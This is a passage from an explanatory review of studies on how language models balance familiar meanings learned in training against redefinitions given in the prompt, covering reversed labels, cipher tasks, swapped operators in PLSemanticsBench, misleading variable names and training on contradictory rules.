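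Small models barely changed their answers when the examples were reversed. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's larger models, fell from 90.3% with ordinary examples to 22.5% with reversed ones, so it mostly followed the prompt. No GPT-3 model went clearly below 50%, even the one with 175 billion parameters. The largest models presumably had the strongest priors too, so the effect of the examples must have grown faster with size than the priors did. A builtin swap gives the model only one line of evidence, compared with 32 examples here, so a model could easily follow the reversed examples and still fail on the swap.

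Results for small models released since then look similar. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models' answers matched reversed labels 51.6% of the time on one set of film reviews and 52.6% on another, about what guessing between two labels would produce.

Further training can change how strongly a model relies on its prior or on the examples in its prompt. Jerry Wei and colleagues compared Google's PaLM models with versions that had been instruction-tuned, meaning fine-tuned on tasks phrased as instructions. Tuning made the models better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" from examples. But when the examples had reversed labels, the tuned models' accuracy against the original labels never fell below chance, whereas an untuned PaLM model's fell as low as 31% because it often followed the reversed labels. Tuning seems to have strengthened the response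 to examples, but the prior even more. This fits the builtin-swap results, in which InstructGPT did worse than the GPT-3 models it came from.

*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports a training method that counters the preference for familiar answers. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples whose labels were arbitrary symbols, so the models could not rely on the labels' usual meanings. Afterwards the models followed reversed labels much better than instruction-tuned models of the same size, although the fine-tuning included no reversed labels. This is fairly direct evidence that developers can reduce a model's reliance on familiar meanings without showing it every possible exception.

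The shift also grows with the amount of evidence. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, modelled the log-odds of an initially unlikely behaviour after $N$ examples of it as

$$b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $b$ is the prior, which is negative for an unlikely behaviour, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence. The exponent makes each new example count for a little less than the one before. The behaviour becomes more likely than not once the expression passes zero, at

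$$N^* = \left(-\frac{b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

With $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, a prior of −3 needs 9 examples to reach the tipping point and a prior of −6 needs 36, so doubling the strength of the prior quadruples the number of examples required.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the model on Llama-3.1-8B, mostly with yes-or-no questions that asked it to take on an unusual personality. Its predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour in conditions left out of the fitting. The researchers report a similar pattern for sentiment labels with permuted meanings. They also intervened on the prior directly, by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, and this moved the tipping point about as far as the equation predicted. (*The Model Says Walk* (2026) measures the balance in another way, by varying the distance in a question about whether to walk or drive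 to a car wash.)

The equation fits the data impressively well, but it has several adjustable parameters and describes average behaviour, so the fit doesn't prove that the model carries out Bayesian inference. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) applies the same kind of equation to a different learning task and proposes that the prior depends on complexity, so that more complicated rules need more evidence. If so, the tipping point depends on a rule's complexity as well as its rarity. Swapping two names is a simple rule, so it should need less evidence than an equally rare but more complicated one.

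### Testing the effect of probability

The broadest behavioural test of these ideas is *Embers of Autoregression*. McCoy and colleagues start from the same use of Bayes' rule. The most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises

$$P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output})$$

In a task such as decoding a cipher, only one message fits the input, so the first factor alone should determine the answer. But a trained network estimates that factor imperfectly, so several messages remain possible. The second factor, how common each message is in general, then helps decide between them.

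The researchers made three predictions from this and from the effect of practice. Models should do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text. They should do better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones. They should also do better on probable inputs, but this effect should be weaker, because the model is given the input and doesn't have to produce it.

The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, mostly by asking for the answer without intermediate steps. For several tasks, they used three sets of sentences. The most probable set came from a news site. For the middle set, they replaced some words with unlikely but grammatical ones, as in "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" For the least probable set, they shuffled the words of the middle set.

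The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on some of the comparisons. Pig Latin moves the first consonants of a word to its end and adds "ay".

| What varied | Task | Probable or common case (%) | Improbable or rare case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Decode a shift of 13 | 51 | 13 |
| Answer | Put reversed words back in order | 97 | 53 |
| Answer | Translate Pig Latin into English | 83 | 28 |
| Answer | Form an acronym from first letters | 76 | 67 |
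| Input | Encode with a shift of 13 | 21 | 11 |
| Input | Give a public figure's date of birth | 99 | 23 |
| Task | Decode a shift of 1, or of 2 | 82 | 2 |
| Task | Form an acronym from first letters, or from second letters | 76 | 3 |
| Task | Sort words alphabetically, or in reverse | 80 | 32 |
| Task | Translate into Pig Latin, or into a variant that adds "uv" | 39 | 13 |

The results mostly match the predictions. Input probability had no significant effect on GPT-4 for reversal, Pig Latin or acronyms. The large effect for birthdays is unsurprising, because the model can't work out a birthday from a name and must have memorised it.

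With a shift of 13, encoding and decoding are the same operation because the alphabet has 26 letters. Yet on the probable sentences, GPT-4 scored 51% when the output was English and 21% when it was cipher text. The difference probably comes from the text the model had to produce, since the procedure was identical.

McCoy and colleagues also examined the models' wrong answers. They changed one word in each ordinary sentence to a similar but implausible one, enciphered the result with a shift of 13, and asked the models to decode it. GPT-4 decoded the last word of "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" as "own". Both models restored the plausible word more often than they gave the correct one. With a shift of 10, which GPT-4 could hardly decode, some of its answers were well-known quotations, including the start of Hamlet's soliloquy. The model relied more on its prior when it could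 get less information from the input.

The evidence about answers is stronger than the evidence about tasks. The researchers chose the sentences, so they can attribute the drop in accuracy to the change in the answer. Scrambled sentences are also ungrammatical, but grammar can't explain the errors on sentences with a single changed word. The researchers didn't vary how often shifts of 1 or 2 appeared in GPT-4's training data, so the link with task frequency is a correlation, and the tasks might differ in difficulty for some other reason.

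McCoy and colleagues tested whether models struggle to sort in reverse alphabetical order because it is rare or because it is backwards. Descending numerical order is about as common in text as ascending order, and GPT-4 scored 80% on descending sorts and 82% on ascending ones, so sorting backwards is evidently not a problem in itself. Frequency explains the cipher results less well. A shift of 13 is the most common in C4, the open web collection used for the counts, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. Its actual training data may have contained a different mix of shifts.

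The researchers did not claim that language models can't do these tasks. Models decoded much more accurately when asked to reason step by step, though they still did better on common shifts and probable answers.

### What reasoning training changed

In 2024 McCoy and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1, an early reasoning model. On the shift cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also used more tokens on improbable answers in all four tasks that varied answer probability.

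The gap between common and rare tasks almost disappeared on the original questions. This could mean that how common a task was no longer affected o1's performance, or that the questions had become too easy to show a difference. To find out, the researchers made two tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 again sorted better in alphabetical order than in reverse. When the enciphered sentences were improbable, o1 did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12, although it had done about equally well with both on ordinary sentences.

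A chain of thought probably makes the shift larger. Once a model has written "`len` now displays its input", the deciding fact is in plain words just before the answer. The prior remains, and it should still affect the answer wherever the written steps leave some doubt. McCoy and colleagues suggest that this could happen if the model makes small errors towards familiar text as it writes the steps, or if it favours a line of reasoning because it leads to a more plausible answer.

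A little evidence supports the second idea. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 decoded a message correctly but repeatedly wrote that its answer might be wrong because the output "does not make sense in English". It then failed to encode a text with a shift of 3, even though its intermediate steps were correct. These single examples show that the behaviour occurs, but not how often. *CipherBank* (2025), a larger study, found that all the models it tested made many errors with names under two of its ciphers. Names are hard to guess from context, so we would expect these errors if models fill in what they fail to decode with plausible text.

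Neither study repeats the full set of tasks from 2023, and both test old models. Current models may well decode any shift of an ordinary sentence, so the 2023 percentages are a poor guide to present accuracy. The harder tests of o1 suggest that a fair repetition would need improbable answers and long inputs, because every model would score near 100% on easy questions.

*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found that models averaged 96% on standard probability exercises and 59% on counterintuitive ones, many of which needed only elementary methods. Models with reasoning switched on generally held up better. The gap is only partly relevant here, because counterintuitive problems are also hard for people and aren't necessarily rare.

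### Counts in open training data

When training data is public, researchers can compare a model's accuracy with how often facts appear in that data. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability that a model recalled it correctly after about 1.7 trillion tokens of training. The correlation appeared early in training and grew stronger over time.

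Frequency also matters for tasks that don't depend on memorised facts. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count the words in lists of up to 100. Its accuracy correlated more strongly with how often the right number appears in C4 than with the number's size, with rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.70. They also tested it on four real variants of Pig Latin, which differ only in the ending for words that begin with a vowel. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 23% on the rarest variant to 42% on the most common.

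Comparisons of whole collections are harder to interpret. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* reports that 84% of the vocabulary in ARC-Easy, the school science test, was among the most common words in FineWeb-Edu, compared with 79% for DCLM and 78% for C4. Models trained on the three collections ranked in the same order on the test. But this is a comparison of only three collections, and FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages selected for their educational value, so it probably also contains more science, which could itself raise scores.

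All of these findings are correlations. Facts that appear often also tend to appear in more varied wording and alongside more related facts, and any of these could help a model. The experiments that set the frequency directly make it likely that frequency itself contributes, but they used much smaller models and artificial material.

How often a term appears in the training data also affects how the model represents it internally. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* describes a method that uses these representations to estimate the term's frequency. The method carried over from one model to another without any counts from the second model's training data. It could help with models whose weights are public but whose training data are not, though not with fully closed models.

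### Recall and context inside the model

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it gives a remembered answer or one from the prompt. Their prompts stated a false capital, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital of Poland. They paired every country with every wrong capital, which made 62,992 prompts, and tested the Pythia models, whose training data are public.

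The more often a country appeared in the training data, the more often the models answered with its real capital. Larger models, up to the 2.8 billion parameters tested, also did so more often, starting with the most frequently mentioned countries. This looks like a prior that strengthens with both the country's frequency in the data and the model's size. The researchers acknowledge, however, that the prompt is ambiguous. A user who writes that London is the capital of Poland may have made a mistake, in which case "Warsaw" is a helpful correction. A swap statement is not ambiguous in this way, because Python will carry it out.

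The researchers then looked at attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Pythia-1.4b has 384 of them. Each head adds something to the score of every possible next token, so the researchers could calculate whether it favoured "Warsaw" or "London". One head consistently favoured the remembered answer. When they reversed and weakened its output, the model gave the capital from the prompt 88% of the time and the remembered one 4% of the time. Because they changed the head's output while the model was running, the result shows that the head affects the choice. The intervention did not transfer well to other kinds of fact, and pushing the model towards the remembered answer was harder.

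*Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) reports similar heads in GPT-2 small, a much older model. Disabling two of them cut the share of remembered answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. The model nearly always copied from the prompt even with those heads active, so the experiment provides little evidence about cases where the prior overrides the prompt. The two heads attended mainly to the false answer in the prompt, although one would expect a head that recalls a fact to attend to the subject of the question.

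Two later studies repeated this work. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) confirmed that changing the strength of such heads changes the share of remembered answers. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) found specialised heads in GPT-2 small and a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. It also confirmed that the heads that favour the remembered fact lower the score of the answer in the prompt rather than directly raise the score of the fact. If the same holds for unusual inputs more generally, a model may register the unusual fact and then partly cancel its effect. The prior and the shift would still add up as before, but a strong prior could be one reason the shift is small.

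Current evidence does not yet show that a single mechanism produces the familiar answer. *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (Kumar, Maity and colleagues, 2026) searched ten code models for a small group of components behind their preference for one programming language over another. The search found a group that beat random groups of the same size in 1 of 15 cases when it could keep 12 components, and in 6 of 15 when it could keep 40. On a scale that runs to 2, the measured preference was about 1.6 on prompts built to force a choice of language and about 0.01 on natural code. The capital-city studies show that recall and context can compete inside a model, but they also rely on short, artificial prompts and a few small models. None of them used redefined names in code, so the components involved in a builtin swap may be quite different.

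## Familiar symbols with new meanings

A builtin swap changes the meaning of only two names in a file, but other tests change the rules of a whole notation. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), for example, tests models on familiar tasks with altered premises, including arithmetic in base 9. Base 9 uses only the digits 0 to 8, and "10" stands for nine, so 15 + 26 equals 42. A model that ignores the base answers 41. Models did substantially worse on the altered tasks, as *Code over Words* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) notes, but those models are now old.

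PLSemanticsBench, the benchmark in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), controls the conflict more closely. Its programs come with a complete set of formal rules, some of which the researchers alter.

### How the benchmark changes the rules

The programs are written in C*, a small language modelled on C in which every variable holds an integer. Each prompt contains a program and the rules for executing it. In the main task, the model has to predict the final value of every variable, and an answer counts as correct only if every value is right.

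A rule has a condition above a line and a step below it. The ordinary rule for the plus sign, slightly simplified, is on the left, and the altered rule is on the right:

$$\frac{v_3 = v_1 + v_2}{\langle v_1 + v_2,\ \sigma\rangle \rightarrow v_3} \qquad\qquad \frac{v_3 = v_1 - v_2}{\langle v_1 + v_2,\ \sigma\rangle \rightarrow v_3}$$

Here $\sigma$ stands for the current values of all the variables. Below the line, two numbers with a plus sign between them turn into a third number. The calculation above the line gives that third number, and only this calculation changes.

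In the swapped condition, plus and minus exchange meanings, as do multiplication and division, "less than" and "greater than", "equal" and "not equal", and "and" and "or". The text of the program stays the same. Take this short example in the style of the benchmark:

```c
int a;
int b;
a = 8;
b = (a + 2);
if (b > a) { b = (b * 2); } else { b = (b - 1); }
```

Under the ordinary rules, `b` starts at 10. Since 10 is greater than 8, the program doubles it to 20. Under the swapped rules, `b` starts at 8 − 2 = 6. The condition `b > a` now means that `b` is less than `a`, which is true, so the program divides `b` by 2 and ends with 3. A single lapse into the usual meaning is enough to spoil the result:

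| How the model reads the program | First value of `b` | Condition | Final value of `b` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rules throughout | 10 | true | 20 |
| Swapped rules throughout | 6 | true | 3 |
| Swapped rules, but `+` as usual | 10 | false | 11 |
| Swapped rules, but `>` as usual | 6 | false | 7 |
| Swapped rules, but `*` as usual | 6 | true | 12 |

In the other condition, unknown signs replace the familiar operators and keywords. The researchers took these signs from the script of Caucasian Albanian, which models have rarely encountered. With simple shapes in place of the real letters, the example becomes:

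```text
int a;
int b;
a ◆ 8;
b ◆ (a ★ 2);
◇ (b ▲ a) { b ◆ (b ● 2); } ○ { b ◆ (b ■ 1); }
```

The rules define ★ as addition, ▲ as "greater than", and so on. The program does the same thing as the original, so `b` ends at 20. The model has to look up every sign, but none of them has a usual meaning that conflicts with its new one.

The researchers wrote each set of rules in two formats. Small-step semantics divides execution into the smallest steps, each with its own rule, while K semantics uses fewer, coarser rules. Before the main test, the researchers checked whether models could match rules with plain English descriptions, choosing from five options. Most models scored close to 100%, even on the altered rules. The models could evidently read the rules, so their failures in the main test come mostly from applying them.

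### Results on short programs

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 162 programs that the researchers adapted by hand from solutions to coding problems. Half the programs have 19 lines or fewer. In each cell, the first number is for K semantics and the second for small-step semantics. The first four models are ordinary chat models told to reason step by step. The others are reasoning models, including three trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

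| Model | Ordinary rules | Swapped operators | Unknown signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70 / 68 | 2 / 4 | 48 / 41 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 77 / 69 | 8 / 3 | 56 / 33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75 / 77 | 3 / 2 | 56 / 48 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78 / 65 | 2 / 3 | 38 / 27 |
| R1-trained Qwen 14B | 81 / 58 | 2 / 2 | 40 / 29 |
| R1-trained Qwen 32B | 93 / 95 | 21 / 3 | 72 / 77 |
| R1-trained Llama 70B | 88 / 89 | 2 / 2 | 58 / 59 |
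| QwQ 32B | 98 / 98 | 71 / 7 | 82 / 86 |
| o3-mini | 100 / 100 | 41 / 63 | 84 / 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 / 100 | 79 / 79 | 94 / 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 / 99 | 97 / 98 | 94 / 100 |

The chat models' scores fell by 62 to 76 percentage points when the operators exchanged meanings, but by only 19 to 40 points when unfamiliar symbols replaced them. Step-by-step reasoning did not help with the swap. Without it, these models scored 24% to 33% under ordinary rules and 4% to 6% under swapped ones. With it, they scored 65% to 78% under ordinary rules but still only 2% to 8% under swapped ones. Writing out the steps probably made the models better at applying the ordinary rules, even when those rules were wrong for the task. A model that writes "8 + 2 = 10" in its second step, using the ordinary meaning of "+", will carry that error through the remaining steps.

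Reasoning training helped some models far more than others. The R1-trained Llama scored only 2% here, although a model of that kind did much better than small chat models on the builtin swap. Success on the builtin swap is weak evidence that a model can handle larger changes of meaning, because the swap changes only two names and the task requires only choosing between two finished pieces of code, which is easier than predicting a result. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost at most three points, so at least some language models can override the usual meaning of an operator.

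The format of the rules also affected scores. QwQ scored 71% under the swap with K semantics but only 7% with small-step semantics, though both describe the same language with the same changes. Small-step semantics has more rules for each operator, so the altered calculation may be easier to overlook. Given this gap, a score from one format is a poor estimate of how well a model can follow a new definition.

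In a second task, models listed the rules that apply as a program runs, using programs in which no variable changes until the last step. Some models did worse under the swap with K semantics, such as o3-mini, which fell from 93% to 65%. With small-step semantics, no model lost more than nine points, and several lost none. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* interprets the results as further evidence that models rely on the usual meanings, but only some of the K results support this. Models may not need to work out what a rule does in order to name it, since they can often find the right one by looking for the plus sign.

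### Why conflict does more damage than unfamiliarity

An unknown sign such as ★ starts with prior log-odds near zero because nothing in training favours one reading over another. Even a weak response to the rule can therefore determine how the model reads the sign. A plus sign starts with a very strong prior for addition, which the rule has to outweigh every time the sign appears. An unknown sign also prompts the model to use the rule, since the model has no other source for an answer, whereas it can complete "8 + 2" from training alone.

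Unknown symbols make programs longer because models usually need several tokens for each of these letters. The median program grew from 81 tokens to 142. Models still did better on this longer version than on the swapped one, so length can't explain why the swap was harder.

The comparison is not perfectly even, however, because swapping the operators changes how much work a program does. A loop that starts with `i` at 1, adds 1 each time and continues while `i < 10` normally runs nine times. Under the swap it never starts, because 1 is not greater than 10. Other programs may run longer than before. These differences might shift the scores somewhat, but they are unlikely to explain a fall from 75% to 3%.

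### What happens in longer programs

The benchmark has two harder sets of programs. A language model produced one by translating competition solutions into C*, and a fuzzer, a tool that assembles random but valid code, generated the other. The researchers used both sets to test the three models that had done best on the short programs.

| Programs | Model | Ordinary rules | Swapped operators | Unknown signs |
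|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | QwQ 32B | 83 / 82 | 31 / 4 | 61 / 63 |
| Translated | GPT-5-mini | 96 / 95 | 76 / 65 | 86 / 90 |
| Translated | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 / 94 | 85 / 87 | 91 / 93 |
| Random | QwQ 32B | 16 / 15 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 1 |
| Random | GPT-5-mini | 51 / 55 | 14 / 17 | 23 / 23 |
| Random | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69 / 69 | 26 / 39 | 49 / 47 |

Gemini scored almost perfectly on short programs, but on the random programs it scored 69% under ordinary rules and only 26% or 39%, depending on the format, when familiar symbols swapped meanings. Unfamiliar symbols lowered its score on the random programs by about 20 points.

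We should expect some decline because small errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right with probability $q$, and its errors are independent, it completes $n$ steps without a mistake with probability $q^n$. The short programs take a median of 20 steps to run, and the random ones take a median of 190. With $q = 0.995$, the chance of a perfect run is 90% for 20 steps and 39% for 190, so an error rate too low to notice in a short test can cause mistakes in most long answers.

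The number of steps explains only part of the difference. The translated programs take a median of 180 steps, almost as many as the random ones, yet Gemini scored 85% to 87% on them under the swap. The random programs are much longer, with a median of 794 lines against 106, and their conditions are nested seven deep instead of one. Their variables also depend on one another in far more ways. A model has to find the relevant line and the current value of each variable before it can apply any rule, and these searches give it more chances to make a mistake. The paper's statistical analysis also links errors on the two harder sets to program size and to dependencies between variables.

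A stricter task required the full record of a run, including every rule and every intermediate state. Only four models produced a completely correct record, even on the short programs. Gemini had the best score, 35% under swapped small-step rules. It scored 32% under ordinary ones, so its main difficulty was the length of the answer.

### Tests of newer models

All eleven models date from 2024 or 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026. Later studies provide partial updates.

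Long answers may have hidden what the models could do. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a smaller task in the same language. The model only has to decide whether a program runs to the end or stops with an error, and which rule was broken if it stops. The altered rules can still change the answer. For example, when multiplication and division swap meanings, `i * 0` is a division by zero and `i / 0` is harmless. The researchers also chose unfamiliar symbols that each take up a single token, so the symbols did not add length. Open coding models still did especially badly with both swapped operators and unfamiliar symbols, so long answers were not the only obstacle for these models. The study did not include the leading commercial models.

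Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial models on digital logic in *When Models Ignore Definitions*. In ordinary Boolean algebra, AB means "A and B", A + B means "A or B", and A′ means "not A". One of their prompts defined AB as A + B and asked for a simpler form of AB + A′B. Under that definition, the expression means "A or B or not A or B", which is always true. ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro answered B, which is correct under the usual meaning. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed this definition but rejected another that gave a common type of logic gate a nonstandard behaviour.

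On the prompts with redefinitions, Claude and ChatGPT each answered six of seven correctly (86%), and Gemini answered five (71%). Seven prompts are too few to rank the models or estimate a failure rate reliably, but the results show that commercial models from late 2025 could still make the familiar mistake on a one-line problem.

The same problem arises with ordinary words. Contracts often give a common word a special meaning and define it once, pages away from where the word is used. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, asked three models multiple-choice questions about contracts, technical documentation and the vocabularies of online communities, with and without the relevant definition. Familiar words with special meanings caused the most errors. The models often repeated the same wrong answer, and neither this consistency nor their stated confidence reliably indicated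 that an answer was wrong.

If the model isn't given the definition, it lacks a fact it needs, so an error is not a failure on a valid input. It is more telling that supplying the definition in real contracts corrected only about half of the errors. Contracts are also difficult in other ways, so some of the remaining errors may be unrelated to the redefined word.

### Edits that leave behaviour unchanged

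A programmer can also make a program unusual without changing what it does, for example by renaming its variables or turning one kind of loop into another. If a model's answers depend only on what the code does, they should stay the same.

*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) tested both kinds of change on short Python functions whose output the models had to predict. The new variable names came from popular Python projects, so they were common but unrelated to the function. GPT-5.2's score fell from 99% to about 76% after either change. Gemini 3 Pro also started at 99% but still scored 98% after renaming and 96% after the other rewrites.

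GPT-5.2's score fell by a similar amount when only the inputs changed, so three quite different changes had about the same effect. One explanation is that the original 99% was too high, perhaps because the published questions were in the model's training data, and any change removed this advantage. The researchers used each company's default settings, so the amount of reasoning those settings allow could also have affected the scores.

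A second study, *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (Orvalho and Kwiatkowska, 2025), got a different result with the same two models and benchmark. It replaced variable names with random strings such as `eAJMfVcq`. GPT-5.2 went from 86% to 87%, while Gemini 3 fell from 77% to 66%. GPT-5.2 may have coped better here because random strings are uninformative, whereas common names from other projects can mislead. That doesn't explain why Gemini did worse, or why both models started so much lower.

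Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also report drops of up to 70 points after loop unrolling, which moves the last one or two rounds of a loop into separate lines after it. These drops probably overstate the effect of unrolling. On one of the two benchmarks, all nine models kept between 24% and 33% of their original scores, whether they had started at 33% or at 100%. Models that differ so much in ability are unlikely to fail in such similar proportions. It is more likely that most of the programs could not be edited this way, for instance because they had no suitable loop, and were scored as failures.

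A review of the models' explanations is more informative. Programmers read every explanation on that benchmark without knowing which model wrote it. The reasoning was flawed for 55% of the correct answers from Llama 3.2, a small model, but for only 0.2% of those from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Both newer models may have been trained on the benchmark, which came out in 2024, but their explanations still nearly always described the program's steps accurately.

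*SCRBench* (2026) tests whether a model can tell if two versions of a program behave the same, rather than whether it can predict an output. Accuracy is generally highest after one edit and tends to fall as edits accumulate, especially for weaker models, while the strongest models are close to perfect. Average accuracy can mislead, however. GPT-4.1 nano recognised 99% of the pairs that behaved differently but only 12% of the pairs that behaved the same, because it almost always answered that they differed.

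### Missing names and misleading names

In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of losing a helpful name from the effect of having a wrong one. They gave the variables and functions in a program either neutral names, such as `var0`, or names from an unrelated program. The model then had to choose between the correct description of the program and the description of the unrelated one. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

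| Model | Original names | Neutral names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92.8 | 81.4 | 52.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6 | 98.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.0 | 99.0 | 76.1 |

The pattern resembles the one in PLSemanticsBench. Three of the four models lost almost nothing when the names became uninformative, but every model lost at least 20 points when the names suggested a different answer. In one code-completion example, the researchers gave the name `even_odd_count` to a function that calculates the average distance of numbers from their mean. GPT-3.5 Turbo completed it with code that counted even and odd numbers.

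Names had much less influence in a separate test, where models had to identify a variable's type, such as a number or a list, from code that made the type clear. Renaming the variable changed accuracy by at most about three percentage points in either direction, and no difference from the original names was statistically significant. The models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, but the result suggests more generally that a misleading name does the most harm when the model has to form an overall impression of a program.

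One variant of the experiment resembles the builtin swap because the model has to keep track of an assignment from earlier in the file. When a program called a function defined elsewhere, Shen and colleagues added a line that assigned that function to a new name, as in `func0 = send_email`, and used the new name everywhere else. To measure the effect of the extra code alone, they also tested versions with an inserted block of similar shape that did nothing.

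When models had to judge whether a description matched the code, the new names lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points compared with the versions that had the idle block. In the 2023 builtin-swap test, models got every item wrong. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the gap is consistent with the idea that models can manage to follow an assignment when the new name is neutral, but find it much harder when the name already has another meaning.

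Models should also change their answers when an edit changes the task. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) altered words in 50 programming problems, for example by replacing "max" with "min", and ran the models' solutions on the original tests. A solution that still passed probably did not reflect the change. The pass rate was 46% when the function kept its original name and 34% when it had a neutral name, so the original name evidently made models more likely to give the standard solution.

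The other 54% may not all have adapted, although the researchers describe them that way. A solution can fail the old tests because it solves the new problem or because it is wrong, and the researchers did not test these solutions against the new problem.

### Training on altered rules

If models rely too much on usual meanings, developers can try training them on examples where those meanings don't help. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned small models to summarise code with neutral names, then tested them on code with misleading names, which they hadn't seen in that training. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B's score on the misleading names rose from 12.3 to 16.0 on a 100-point scale that measures overlap with a reference summary, but its score on the original names fell from 22.2 to 20.7. The training helped only partly with misleading names, which are harder than neutral ones, and it made the model less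 able to benefit from good names.

Another approach is to change a symbol's meaning from one example to the next. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) does this with GSM8k+, a version of a well-known set of school mathematics problems. In both training and testing, each example gives the model its own definitions of the four arithmetic signs. For instance, if $a + b$ means $a + b - 2$ in the usual notation, then 3 + 4 is 5. Because the definitions keep changing, memorising any one of them helps little.

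Xu and colleagues trained a model on pairs of contradictory rules from *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which the player can rewrite the rules. A wall normally blocks the way, but if the words on the board read "wall is you", the player controls the wall. Each training pair shows the same board with two opposing rules, such as "wall is stop" and "wall is pass". The model has to write a short program that describes how the game works under the rule in force, and ordinary search software then uses the program to plan moves. The quantity that training reduces is

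$$L = -\log p(c^{+} \mid v, r^{+}) - \lambda \log p(c^{-} \mid v, r^{-})$$

where $v$ is the board, $r^{+}$ and $r^{-}$ are the familiar and the contradictory rule, and $c^{+}$ and $c^{-}$ are the correct programs for them. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 2, so the contradictory rule counts double.

Pairing ensures that ignoring the rule raises the loss substantially, whereas ignoring a rare exception in pre-training raises it by almost nothing. In a balanced set of pairs, the usual meaning is wrong half the time. With equal weights, a model that ignored the rule could do no better than even odds on the part of the program that differs, which gives a loss of about 0.69 for each choice.

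The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on about 600 paired examples. It solved 75.6% of levels whose rules conflict with common sense, compared with 60.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. On levels with familiar rules, it solved 93.3%, compared with 88.9%. The larger gain on conflicting rules is expected if the method works as intended, but that test had only 45 levels, so the difference is seven levels. Some of the gain may also come from the double weight on contradictory rules rather than from the pairing.

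The trained model scored 74.3% on new boards and 76.4% on familiar ones. It scored 72.4% on combinations of rules that it had not trained on, such as "wall is melt", while a Qwen model about ten times its size scored 48.2%. The trained model did transfer what it learned to new rules, but only within one game with a small vocabulary.

Xu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to natural language. When prompts described the game in English, Llama 3 70B assigned 0.18 more probability to the move that fit the usual meanings than to the move that followed from the rules. When the rules were written as code, it assigned 0.29 more to the move that followed from them. Code alone can't be enough to fix the problem, since the builtin swap is itself written in code. Code may help mainly when it states the new rule in terms that don't already have a conflicting meaning.

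Reinforcement learning might teach a more general habit of working through a problem. *Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai et al., 2025) compares it with fine-tuning, using programs that contain a hidden number. For example, a program might return $x + r$ if the hidden integer $r$ is greater than 5, and $x \times r$ otherwise. Given that it returned 8 when $x$ was 2, the problem is to find what it would have returned if $x$ had been 3. Since 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 4 = 8, $r$ could be 6 or 4. The complete answer is "9 or 12", because 3 + 6 = 9 and 3 × 4 = 12.

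This task is a clear test of transfer, because the training programs contained only simple if-else conditions. It offers only indirect evidence about redefinitions, since no symbol changes its meaning. One copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned from a stronger model's written reasoning, and another learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each complete answer. The table shows the percentage of complete answers.

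| Test programs | Before training | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple conditions, as in training | 13.9 | 59.0 | 67.8 |
| Longer conditions | 28.2 | 41.7 | 58.3 |
| Several hidden numbers | 17.9 | 23.3 | 36.3 |
| While loops | 3.3 | 2.1 | 8.1 |

Both methods worked well on programs like those in training, but reinforcement learning worked better than fine-tuning on other programs. It also improved performance on word problems in English, where fine-tuning failed. Vashishtha and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning teaches skills that generalise. This is fair relative to fine-tuning, but 8.1% on while loops is still very low. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model without this special training, scored 74.4% on them.

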